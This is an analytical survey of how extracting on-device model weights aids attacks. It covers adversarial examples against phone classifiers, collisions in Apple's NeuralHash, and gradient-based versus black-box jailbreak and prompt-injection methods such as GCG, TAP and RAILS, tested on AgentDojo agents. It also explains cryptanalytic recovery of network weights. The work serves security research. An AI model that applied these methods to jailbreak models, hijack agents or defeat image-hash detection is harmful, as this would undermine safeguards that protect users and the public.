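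Most of the difficulty comes from the way developers compress models for phones. A compressed model often stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, together with a zero point *z* and a scale *s*. The ONNX version includes a step that turns a stored number *x* back into the real weight, (*x* − *z*) · *s*. If *z* is 128 and *s* is 0.02, a stored 178 becomes 1.0. The PyTorch converter can't handle this step, so REOM calculates the real weights in advance, writes them into the model and deletes the step.

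REOM also replaces operations that exist only in mobile frameworks with combinations of basic ones, such as a division, an addition and a clipping step. If a developer has used a custom or outdated operation, REOM looks for a standard one with a similar name and accepts it if the outputs nearly match on 100 random inputs. This method worked for only 6 of the 24 models that needed it, and the other 18 were REOM's only failures.

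The conversions were accurate. Most outputs differed from the original model's by less than a thousandth of the output range, and accuracy on nine classifiers changed by at most 1.36 percentage points. But the 92.6% is a share of the models that Zhou and colleagues had already extracted, so it doesn't measure how many app models an attacker can read.

They then attacked those nine classifiers, using 848 images for the fruit model and 10,000 for each of the others, and counting only images that the model had labelled correctly. They computed adversarial examples on the converted model and tried them on the original. For comparison, they did the same with a surrogate, a similar public model that they had fine-tuned for the task. The table gives success rates for PGD, with limits on the Euclidean size of the change:

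| Classifier | Any wrong label, size 0.01, converted model | Any wrong label, size 1.0, converted model | Any wrong label, size 1.0, surrogate | Chosen label, size 1.0, converted model | Chosen label, size 1.0, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.90% | 99.55% | 4.02% | 86.41% | 1.37% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 100% | 3.02% | 99.88% | 4.15% |
| ImageNet | 89.03% | 99.65% | 10.23% | 98.41% | 0.02% |
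| Sign language | 0.60% | 100% | 12.42% | 89.74% | 2.95% |
| Plant | 72.31% | 99.92% | 41.40% | 95.90% | 3.68% |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% | 99.87% | 30.86% | 92.61% | 10.59% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 100% | 1.96% | 90.34% | 1.23% |
| Insect | 41.82% | 96.27% | 23.89% | 71.89% | 2.88% |
| Bird | 56.00% | 99.49% | 27.72% | 96.13% | 0.68% |

With changes of size 1.0, attacks using the converted model succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when any wrong label would do, compared with 2% to 41% for the surrogate. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the surrogate succeeded on less than 5% of images for eight of the nine classifiers, while the converted model succeeded on at least 72% for all nine. With changes of size 0.01, even exact gradients produced the chosen label on only 19% of images for the cassava model and less than 4% for every other model.

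### What the REOM comparison measures

The paper's headline result is that success rises from 10.23% to 89.03% with a change a hundred times smaller. Both numbers come from the ImageNet classifier, the first from the surrogate at size 1.0 and the second from the converted model at size 0.01. The gap is wider when the sizes are equal. At size 0.01, the surrogate's rate is 4.56% and the converted model's is 89.03%. At size 1.0, the rates are 10.23% and 99.65%.

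The headline is misleading because the ImageNet classifier was the easiest of the nine to fool with a tiny change. Attacks on four of the others succeeded less than 5% of the time at size 0.01, even with exact gradients. With sizes paired as in the headline, success on those four falls when the attacker switches to the converted model, for example from 12.42% to 0.60% on sign language. At equal sizes, the model's own gradients gave higher success than a surrogate's on all nine classifiers, but they don't make every model vulnerable to changes a hundred times smaller.

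The study also doesn't show how much gradients add to queries. The surrogate attack doesn't use the target's answers, though an attacker with a local copy could query it without limit. Judging by Square Attack's results on undefended classifiers, a local query attack might close much of the gap at size 1.0, but less of it at 0.01, where such small changes leave little room for error in a rough gradient estimate. Zhou and colleagues ran two query-based attacks, but only to check that the converted models behaved like the originals, and they allowed changes of size 15.

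### Attacking an iPhone model through its Android copy

Apple's Core ML format reveals less than TensorFlow Lite. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) could read a Core ML model's structure but not its trained weights, so they treat the format as gray-box in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*. They found 1,883 models in 334 iPhone apps. For 332 of them (17.63%), the Android version of the app contained the same model, usually unprotected.

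For ten such pairs, Hu and colleagues rebuilt the Android copy in PyTorch, ran ten attacks on it and tried the resulting images on the iPhone model. The attacks succeeded 72% of the time on the Android copy and 70% on the iPhone model, although the paper's introduction gives the iPhone figure as 75%. Attacks using surrogates from TensorFlow Hub succeeded only 34% of the time, and two of the ten models had no similar enough surrogate there to try. Some of the altered images also worked in the running apps. A celebrity look-alike app misread a person's gender, and a bird app mistook an Australian magpie for a satin bowerbird.

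A developer who protects the weights on one platform but ships them readable on another has therefore protected very little. The readable copy doesn't have to be current. In one pair, the Android app had version 17 of a bird model and the iPhone app had version 18, yet attack success fell only from 78% to 76%. A leaked model may thus remain a good surrogate after the developer updates the original, at least if the update is small. But the method needs a readable counterpart, and Hu and colleagues found one for fewer than a fifth of the iPhone models.

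### NeuralHash

Research on Apple's NeuralHash comes closer to comparing weights with queries, because different teams have attacked the same model using each kind of access. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism, but the model is still on its devices.

NeuralHash gives each image a 96-bit fingerprint, or hash, that should stay the same when someone crops or recompresses the image. A small neural network turns the image into 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix turns those into 96. Each of the 96 becomes a 1 if it is positive and a 0 otherwise. An attacker may want to change an image's hash to escape detection, or to give a harmless image the same hash as an illegal one, which could get an innocent person flagged. Two different images with the same hash are called a collision.

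The weights were soon exposed. The blog Educated Guesswork reported that someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reverse engineered the algorithm from Apple's software and built a tool to convert it to ONNX. Cory Cornelius then used that work to construct a pair of images with the same hash.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, made such collisions routine with a model that they extracted from a Mac. For each bit *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the number before the model reduces it to 0 or 1, and let *s*ᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on the sign that the attacker needs. They minimised:

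*L* = (1/96) · Σ max(0, −*s*ᵢ*y*ᵢ)

The loss counts only the bits that are still wrong and reaches zero when none are left. Its gradient shows how to move every wrong bit towards its threshold at once. A query returns only the final bits, so an attacker without the weights can't tell how close a wrong bit is to flipping.

Struppek and colleagues computed the hashes of 20,580 dog photos to stand in for the list of illegal images. They took 10,000 other photos and tried to alter each one so that its hash exactly matched the nearest hash on the list. This worked for 90.81% of them, after 1,190 steps on average, and most of the changes were hard to see.

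Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tried to make 100 images match chosen hashes without using gradients. They tested six query attacks, with up to about 5,000 queries per image, and counted an attempt as successful if the resulting hash differed from the chosen one in at most a tenth of its bits. None of the attacks succeeded on any image. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, came closer by searching for blends of 250 stock images that would match a chosen hash. They used this method because the hash of a blend of two pictures changes gradually with the proportions. The search produced hashes much closer to the target than chance would, but no exact match.

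The 90.81% and 0% results came from different conditions. Madden and colleagues set a strict limit on how much the image could change, while Struppek and colleagues only penalised visible changes and aimed each image at the nearest of 20,580 hashes. A budget of 5,000 queries is also small for an attacker with a local copy, since a device that answers 20 queries a second can run 2 million in about 28 hours. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier attack on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's equivalent, that succeeded on 83% of images with about 2 million queries, although it allowed nearly a third of the bits to differ. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries seems to need gradients to hit a chosen hash, but these results don't show what millions of queries would achieve on NeuralHash.

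Escaping detection is much easier, and having the weights helps less. Struppek and colleagues used gradients to change the hash of every image they tried in about five steps, but Bhatia and Meng changed the hash in all 10,000 of their tests just by blending in a little of another picture. Mirroring a photo flips 29% of its hash bits on average. The weights matter more if the detector also accepts near-matches and the attacker wants the picture to look untouched. Under those conditions, Madden and colleagues' best query attack changed at least 30% of the bits on only 28% of images, whereas Struppek and colleagues could flip more than half the bits of every image with gradients.

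An attacker who will accept any collision needs no gradients. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, which first appeared in 2024, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces. They found 12 collisions between different-looking pictures, the earliest after about 70,000 hashes. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸ hashes, or 280 trillion. The same number of pictures without people produced no collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the 12 collisions as the first exact ones between unaltered images, though Bhatia and Meng credit others with finding some in 2021.

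These collisions are much less useful for framing someone than the ones Struppek and colleagues made. The 202,599 photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions mean that about one pair in 1.7 billion matches. An attacker who needed to match one particular hash would have to search through a comparable number of faces. The search was black-box, but it ran on a model that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had extracted from an iPhone and converted so they could query it on other machines.

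## Why gradients help less against language models

Gradients greatly raised success rates against hardened image classifiers and made exact NeuralHash matches routine. They have helped much less against language models, and in some tests not at all. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them.

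### Swapping tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. PGD can raise a colour value in an image from 100 to 102 and the image stays valid, but there is no token 2% of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker has to swap whole tokens, and with Llama 2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

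The model does have gradients with respect to text. Its first step replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token *u* with token *v* changes the loss by roughly:

Δ*L* ≈ *g* · (*e*ᵥ − *e*ᵤ)

where *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵥ are the two embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token string. But the estimate is reliable only for small moves, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable".

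Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The attacker chooses an opening for the model's reply, such as one that agrees to the request, and looks for a string that makes this opening likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability. Each step works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements at each position, commonly 256.
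2. Draw a few hundred candidates at random from these lists, each of which changes one token of the current string.
3. Run the model on every candidate and calculate its true loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

The original GCG attack took 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000 runs of the model. Computing a gradient takes about as long as three runs, so more than 99% of the work goes into testing candidates, which anyone with score access can do. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still chooses among candidates by their true loss.

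An accurate shortlist would be very valuable because it rules out more than 99% of the vocabulary at each position. But the ranking is rough, and *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that it mixes up direction and distance. Suppose the gradient has length 1, and one token lies 10 units away at a cosine of 0.3 to the direction of steepest descent, while another lies 2 units away at a cosine of 0.9. The formula predicts that loss will drop by 3 for the first token and 1.8 for the second, so GCG ranks the first higher, even though the estimate is less reliable over the longer distance.

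*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used the same gradient estimate to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Successful replacements came almost evenly from all parts of the gradient's ranking, although the top ranks occasionally included unusually good ones. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a random shortlist should do nearly as well as one chosen by gradient.

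### A black-box search that beat GCG

Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) searches over whole messages instead of single tokens and needs only the target's replies. An attacker language model proposes several versions of a message, the target responds to each, and a second model scores the responses. TAP keeps only the best versions, which the attacker model then revises using the scores and replies. Because a language model writes the candidates, nearly all of them are meaningful text, whereas GCG's strings are mostly gibberish.

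In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where a model uses tools to handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and chat messages. In each of four domains, they paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four malicious ones, for 80 pairs in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the malicious action, such as sending the attacker's email. They ran each attack four times from different starting points and tested every resulting injection six times.

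The target was Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Some injections were optimised for one task, while "universal" ones had to work across many:

| Attack | Success, single task | Success, universal | Hours per run, single task | Hours per run, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (black-box) | 44.6% | 45.2% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| GCG (white-box) | 23.0% | 24.1% | 1.5 | 21.9 |

TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG and finished sooner. With Hofer and colleagues' settings, a single-task run of TAP considers at most roughly a hundred candidate messages, while GCG tests 204,800 strings.

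But the two attacks differed in much more than access. TAP could write the whole injection in single-task runs, while GCG could change only 30 tokens around a fixed instruction. TAP's evaluator received the target's full response and its attempted actions, whereas GCG optimized only for getting the target to begin its reply with a promise to comply. TAP also used GPT-5 as its attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues substituted the weaker GPT-5-mini, universal TAP's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. Single-task TAP's rate fell only to 36.6%. A capable attacker model can evidently make up for not having the weights, but this comparison can't show how much the gradients helped.

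### Random replacements instead of gradients

To isolate the gradient's effect, Hofer and colleagues reran GCG with replacement tokens drawn at random instead of chosen by gradient. They kept the loss, the number of candidates and all other settings the same. In the chat and office domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. The random version also succeeded at least once in four runs on about 67% of task pairs, compared with 50% for the gradient version.

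This is the most direct test of what gradients add, and it showed no benefit. It covered only one small model and half the domains, so the random version's lead may be chance. The result is also consistent with gradients giving a modest advantage on other models, but a large advantage like the one seen on robust image classifiers would probably have shown up.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. Its method, RAILS, starts from a random string, tries 1,024 random token swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using the same string length and a budget of 250,000 evaluations each, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

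The full version of RAILS reached 80%. It uses a stricter loss that ignores later words of the desired opening until the model gets the earlier ones right. It also saves every string it tries, picks a varied set instead of only those with the lowest loss, and checks which of them produce a harmful answer before the final attack. Removing the stricter loss, or allowing only one final attempt, lowered the result by only 2 or 3 points, so most of the gain probably came from choosing among the saved strings. That step works around a flaw in the objective, which is that a model may begin its reply as the attacker wants and then refuse anyway. A GCG attacker could add the same step, so the gap between 80% and 45% is not evidence against gradients.

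### What scores add

With both random-replacement GCG and RAILS, the attacker needs a score after each swap to know whether the desired opening became slightly more likely, even if the model still refuses. Many hosted services return only text, which rules out both methods as well as GCG itself.

Nurlanov and colleagues collected success rates for attacks with different kinds of feedback on the same benchmark, taking the figures for the rival methods from earlier publications. In the table, PAIR is the simpler method that TAP extends, BEAST builds a string by adding likely tokens one at a time, and PRS searches at random for a string to place inside a long hand-written template:

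| Attack | Feedback from the target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients and scores | 43.9% | 9.0% | 90.2% |
| RAILS | Scores | 90.2% | 92.7% | 100% |
| PRS | Scores | 82.0% | 95.0% | 82.9% |
| BEAST | Scores | 0.0% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| PAIR | Text | 9.8% | 24.4% | 63.4% |
| TAP | Text | 7.3% | 2.4% | 65.0% |

On Llama 2 and Llama 3, which refuse harmful requests more reliably than Vicuna, the best attacks with scores succeeded far more often than the attacks that saw only text. BEAST's results show that an attack can also use scores poorly. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, because RAILS may test more than 600,000 strings in a run while TAP tries very few messages. Switching the attacker model from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini also changed the results. How much scores help is therefore uncertain, but on these models they seem to help much more than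 gradients do.

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small advantage for white-box methods. It tested 20 attacks using 100 harmful requests and 11 target models, five of which had open weights and so allowed a direct comparison of white-box and black-box methods. The four white-box methods turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 22.5% of cases on average, compared with 21.0% for black-box methods that use a language model to search for or refine prompts. The white-box methods logged an average of 59.3 queries per request and the black-box ones 2.4, although these counts may include calls to assistant models.

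These averages combine methods with very different success rates. GPTFUZZER, a black-box method in which a language model rewrites jailbreak templates, had the highest success rate on the open models, at 84.6%. The two best white-box methods, IFSJ at 72.2% and AutoDAN at 60.9%, don't need gradients. IFSJ uses the model's output scores to choose examples for the prompt, and AutoDAN is an evolutionary search. The two methods that use gradients, COLD and GCG, succeeded on 27.8% and 8.2% of requests, both below the 32.2% for TAP, another black-box method.

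GCG's 8.2% is almost certainly too low. Hong and colleagues set its batch size to 1, so each step tested one candidate instead of the original 512. GCG relies on this testing to correct a rough shortlist of candidates, so the change removed most of its effectiveness. They also warn against ranking whole categories of attack, because removing a single method can reverse the order.

For text attacks on a sealed on-device model, whether the maker returns token probabilities may matter more than whether an attacker can compute gradients. RAILS needed an average of 173 rounds, or about 177,000 scored strings, for its first success on Llama 2. A device that scored one string a second would take about two days, with no one monitoring the queries. If the interface returned only text, the attacker would have to use methods such as TAP or prepare the attack on another model.

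### Attacks prepared on other models

Gradient attacks built on a small open model transfer poorly to the largest hosted models. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 task pairs:

| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
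| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

The source rates are higher than in the main experiment because this test included only pairs on which GCG had already worked. Access to another model's weights gave an attacker almost no advantage against GPT-5. When TAP attacked GPT-5 directly, its universal injections succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but they worked at least once in four runs on 30% of task pairs.

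Size alone doesn't explain the failures. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model, yet universal attacks kept about half or more of their effect on it, and attacks tailored to one task kept 40%. A developer that releases a small model and hosts a larger one from the same family may therefore give attackers a useful surrogate for the larger one.

Attacks also transfer better when they are prepared on more source models, and this is easier without gradients. GCG's gradient is tied to one model's vocabulary, so combining models with different vocabularies is difficult. RAILS uses no gradients, so it can test the same string on each model and add up the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues prepared attacks on groups of three open models and tried them on hosted ones. Attacks from the best groups succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and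 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, while published GCG transfer attacks had reached 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%. All three hosted models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model and acknowledge that attacks prepared on several might have transferred better.

### Better gradient attacks

These results show only that GCG gains little from access to the weights. An attacker who holds the weights can also run TAP and RAILS without limit, and may not even need a jailbreak, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards altogether.

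GCG looks weak on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li et al., 2025) used it to request harmful answers from three models and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with 1 billion and 4.0% with 20 billion. The paper suggests this is because larger models have more irregular loss surfaces. But the models also differed in maker and safety training, and the attack ran for only 200 steps of 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of GCG's original budget.

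*Claudini* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that white-box attacks had room to improve. AI agents received the code and results of 33 earlier attacks, then wrote, tested and revised new algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks messages for safety. With the same compute per attack, the best earlier method made it pass 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen, and the best new one made it pass 80%. A good white-box attack can evidently fool a 20-billion-parameter model, although fooling a safety checker is a different task from obtaining a harmful answer.

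Another test targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 tasks, and the best new method succeeded on all 50. The agents had developed the new method on three smaller, unrelated models with random token strings as the goal, so it wasn't tailored to Meta's model. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of known attacks and adjusting their settings. For instance, one of the best new algorithms against the safety checker combined parts of TAO-Attack with a version of GCG that carries momentum from step to step.

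These gains don't show how much the gradients contributed, because the new algorithms also search differently, for example by perturbing a string when progress stalls. A similar effort might improve RAILS or TAP by as much, but nobody has yet reported a comparison of similarly refined attacks using equal compute. Nasr and colleagues compared carefully tuned attacks against a defence that adds a protective prompt. Their gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests, and an attack that trained a language model to write better prompts succeeded on 98%. Both rates are so close to 100% that neither approach had a meaningful advantage.

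### Images as input

Many language models now accept images, which lets an attacker avoid the problem of discrete tokens. An encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which the model combines with the text. The attacker can use the same loss as GCG, the improbability of a chosen reply, and compute its gradient back to the pixels. PGD then works as it does on an image classifier, and the attacker doesn't have to convert the result back into tokens.

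Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, add that developers often train image encoders separately on large image collections, so the encoders inherit the weaknesses of ordinary image models. An altered picture that fools a standard classifier can also mislead the encoder, and the error passes into the language model. Attackers can therefore exploit these weaknesses without the target's weights, especially if the developer used a public encoder, which can serve as a surrogate.

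Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, 58 of which involved images or video. Of the 65, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mixture. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often each kind of attack succeeds, but they show that attackers have options without gradients. Access to the weights probably still helps an attacker more against a model that accepts images than against the same model restricted to text, because the obstacle that makes gradients unreliable for text is absent for images.

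## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can only query a model has to build a copy from its answers, whereas one who can read the weights can just copy the file. Building a copy might be worthwhile if it is close enough to the original to support gradient attacks.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. An accurate copy does the task about as well as the target, while a high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output as the target on every valid input, including its mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants a cheap rival product, but an attacker who wants white-box access needs close to perfect fidelity.

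### Training a copy on the target's answers

To make an accurate copy of a model, an attacker collects suitable inputs, records the model's answers to them and trains a new network to give the same answers. This method, called distillation, needs no human labels or knowledge of the target's architecture. Labeling the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a hosted model would cost $120 at the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited. With a model running on a phone at 20 queries a second, it would take about 42 minutes.

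Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly, while agreement is the share on which it gives the same label as the target. If the target and the copy each label 90 of 100 images correctly but make their mistakes on different images, they agree on only 80.

A copied model can agree poorly with its target even when the attacker has a lot of help. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) copied two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers. They first recovered some of the weights using gradients and hidden activations that a real attacker wouldn't have, then trained the rest of the copy on the targets' labels. The copies agreed with their targets 56.40% and 58.29% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Copies made by ordinary distillation agreed less often. Fully connected networks are poorly suited to photos, so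 these figures may understate what an attacker could achieve with a better architecture and more queries.

On two very small targets, agreement reached 98.90% to 99.92%, but high agreement didn't mean that the weights were right. When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the target's true weights in the step that determines the signs of the neurons, they got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the target. Agreement measures only whether the copy and the target give the same label on the tested inputs. A gradient attack depends on how the scores change around those inputs, which can differ considerably between networks that give the same labels.

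### How a kink reveals a neuron's weights

Exact recovery works by measuring how the slope of the network's output changes as its input changes. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron applies this function to the sum of its weighted inputs, so it is on when the sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

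Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3 · max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4) − 2 · max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)

The attacker sees only the value of *f*. With *x*₂ held at 0, the output is flat until *x*₁ reaches −1, then falls with slope −2 until *x*₁ reaches 4, then rises with slope 1. The attacker finds the two kinks by binary search, comparing the slopes at the ends of each interval and halving any interval where they differ.

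At each kink *x*, the attacker picks a direction Δ and a small step *h* and computes:

*D* = [ *f*(*x* + *h*Δ) + *f*(*x* − *h*Δ) − 2*f*(*x*) ] / *h*

*D* is zero on a straight stretch, so neurons that don't switch cancel out. This leaves *c* · |*w* · Δ|, where *w* holds the switching neuron's incoming weights and *c* is its outgoing weight.

| Direction of the step | *D* at the kink (4, 0) | *D* at the kink (−1, 0) |
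|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ only | 3 | −2 |
| *x*₂ only | 6 | −2 |
| Both together | 9 | 0 |

At (4, 0), the second weight is twice the first, and both have the same sign because their effects add up when both inputs move (3 + 6 = 9). At (−1, 0), the weights are equal in size, but their effects cancel when both inputs move, so their signs are opposite. The attacker now has weights (1, 2) for the first neuron and (1, −1) for the second. Each neuron's total is zero at its kink, so the constants are −4 for the first and +1 for the second.

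The scale of these weights is still unknown, but it doesn't matter, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output the same. The attacker does need the overall sign, because a neuron that turns on when *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ exceeds 4 and one that turns off there produce the same kink. To tell them apart, the attacker moves away from (4, 0) in a direction that leaves the other neuron's total at 5. The output rises from −10 at (4, 0) to −1 at (5, 1) but stays at −10 on the way to (3, −1), so the neuron is off on that side. The same test gives the other neuron's sign, and the table gives the outgoing weights, 3 and −2, so the copy is now exact. Apart from the binary search, the measurements in the table took 14 queries.

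### Deeper networks

Single-layer versions of this attack existed before 2020. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended it to several layers by treating extraction like an attack on a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. In a deep network, a kink may belong to any layer, so the attacker runs the calculation at many kinks as if they all belonged to the first. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while kinks from deeper layers give results that don't match. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

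Errors grow from one layer to the next. The slope measurements give first-layer weights to within about one part in a million. By the second layer the error is about one part in ten thousand, which can make the third layer unrecoverable, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov refined each layer before moving to the next. They recovered a classifier of handwritten digits with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output did not differ from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 on any input. That many queries would cost about $7,100 at $2.40 per thousand, or take 41 hours on the phone from the earlier examples.

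Their hardest problem was recovering the signs. The test in the worked example needs an input that changes one neuron without changing any others in its layer, and in many networks no such input exists. They then had to try every combination of signs in the layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. The attack nudges the input in a direction that affects one neuron strongly and the others weakly. If the neuron is off, it blocks the strong effect and the output tends to move less. A single test can give the wrong answer, so the attack repeats it at 200 points for most neurons. It recovered all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

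That result covers only the signs, because the experiment started from the correct sizes of the weights. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods couldn't recover those sizes beyond about the third layer. The equations at deeper kinks often didn't contain enough information, and kinks from still deeper layers could be mistaken for kinks in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, Liu's team ran the first complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers, each with only eight neurons. The copies matched the originals to within 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

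Attackers also had to know the architecture in advance, but two 2026 papers removed that requirement for some networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess the width of a layer and try to recover the next one. If the guess is three neurons too high, the recovered weights end in exactly three zeros. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do something similar for convolutional networks, which use sliding filters. Each neuron takes input from one small patch of the image, so the pattern of nonzero weights shows the size and spacing of the filters. Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every model they tested.

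### Recovering weights from labels alone

If a model returns only a label, an attacker can't measure its slopes directly or use them to find the kinks. But the boundary between two labels is flat where no neuron switches on or off, and usually bends where one does. The attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search, follow the boundary until it bends, and use its angle on each side of the bend in place of the missing slopes.

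*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attack took several hours on one processor core for networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but those networks had at most four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters were connections to the inputs. Its running time also grew exponentially, again because of the signs.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) removed the exponential search and reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimated another 8.5 hours for the signs.

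This falls well short of showing that labels reveal a million weights. To save time, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues computed gradients from the target's own weights instead of estimating them from labels. They assumed that they had recovered each earlier layer perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks.

That sorting may take far longer. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed the method on a small sample of bends and estimated 825,846 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer of a network with the same dimensions. Their own method took 6.36 hours. It computes a rough weight direction from each bend and checks whether two directions are nearly parallel, which is much quicker than the original test. They still used the target's gradients to find the bends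 on that network, but on smaller ones they worked from labels alone:

| What they recovered | Running time | Queries | Time at 20 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of 64 neurons, except signs | 3 minutes | 21 million | 12 days |
| Second layer of 64 neurons, except signs | 4.2 hours | 1.8 billion | 2.9 years |
| 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer, except signs | 6.6 hours | 4.9 billion | 7.7 years |
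| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 12.7 hours | 2.1 billion | 3.3 years |

LeNet-5 is a small digit classifier whose two convolutional layers contain only 2,550 weights. Recovering them takes about 2.1 billion queries, and finishing in 12.7 hours requires a target that answers about 46,000 queries a second. At $2.40 per thousand, the queries would cost $5 million. An earlier attack that used the network's numerical outputs needed 164 million queries for the same layers, so hiding those outputs multiplied the number of queries by about 13.

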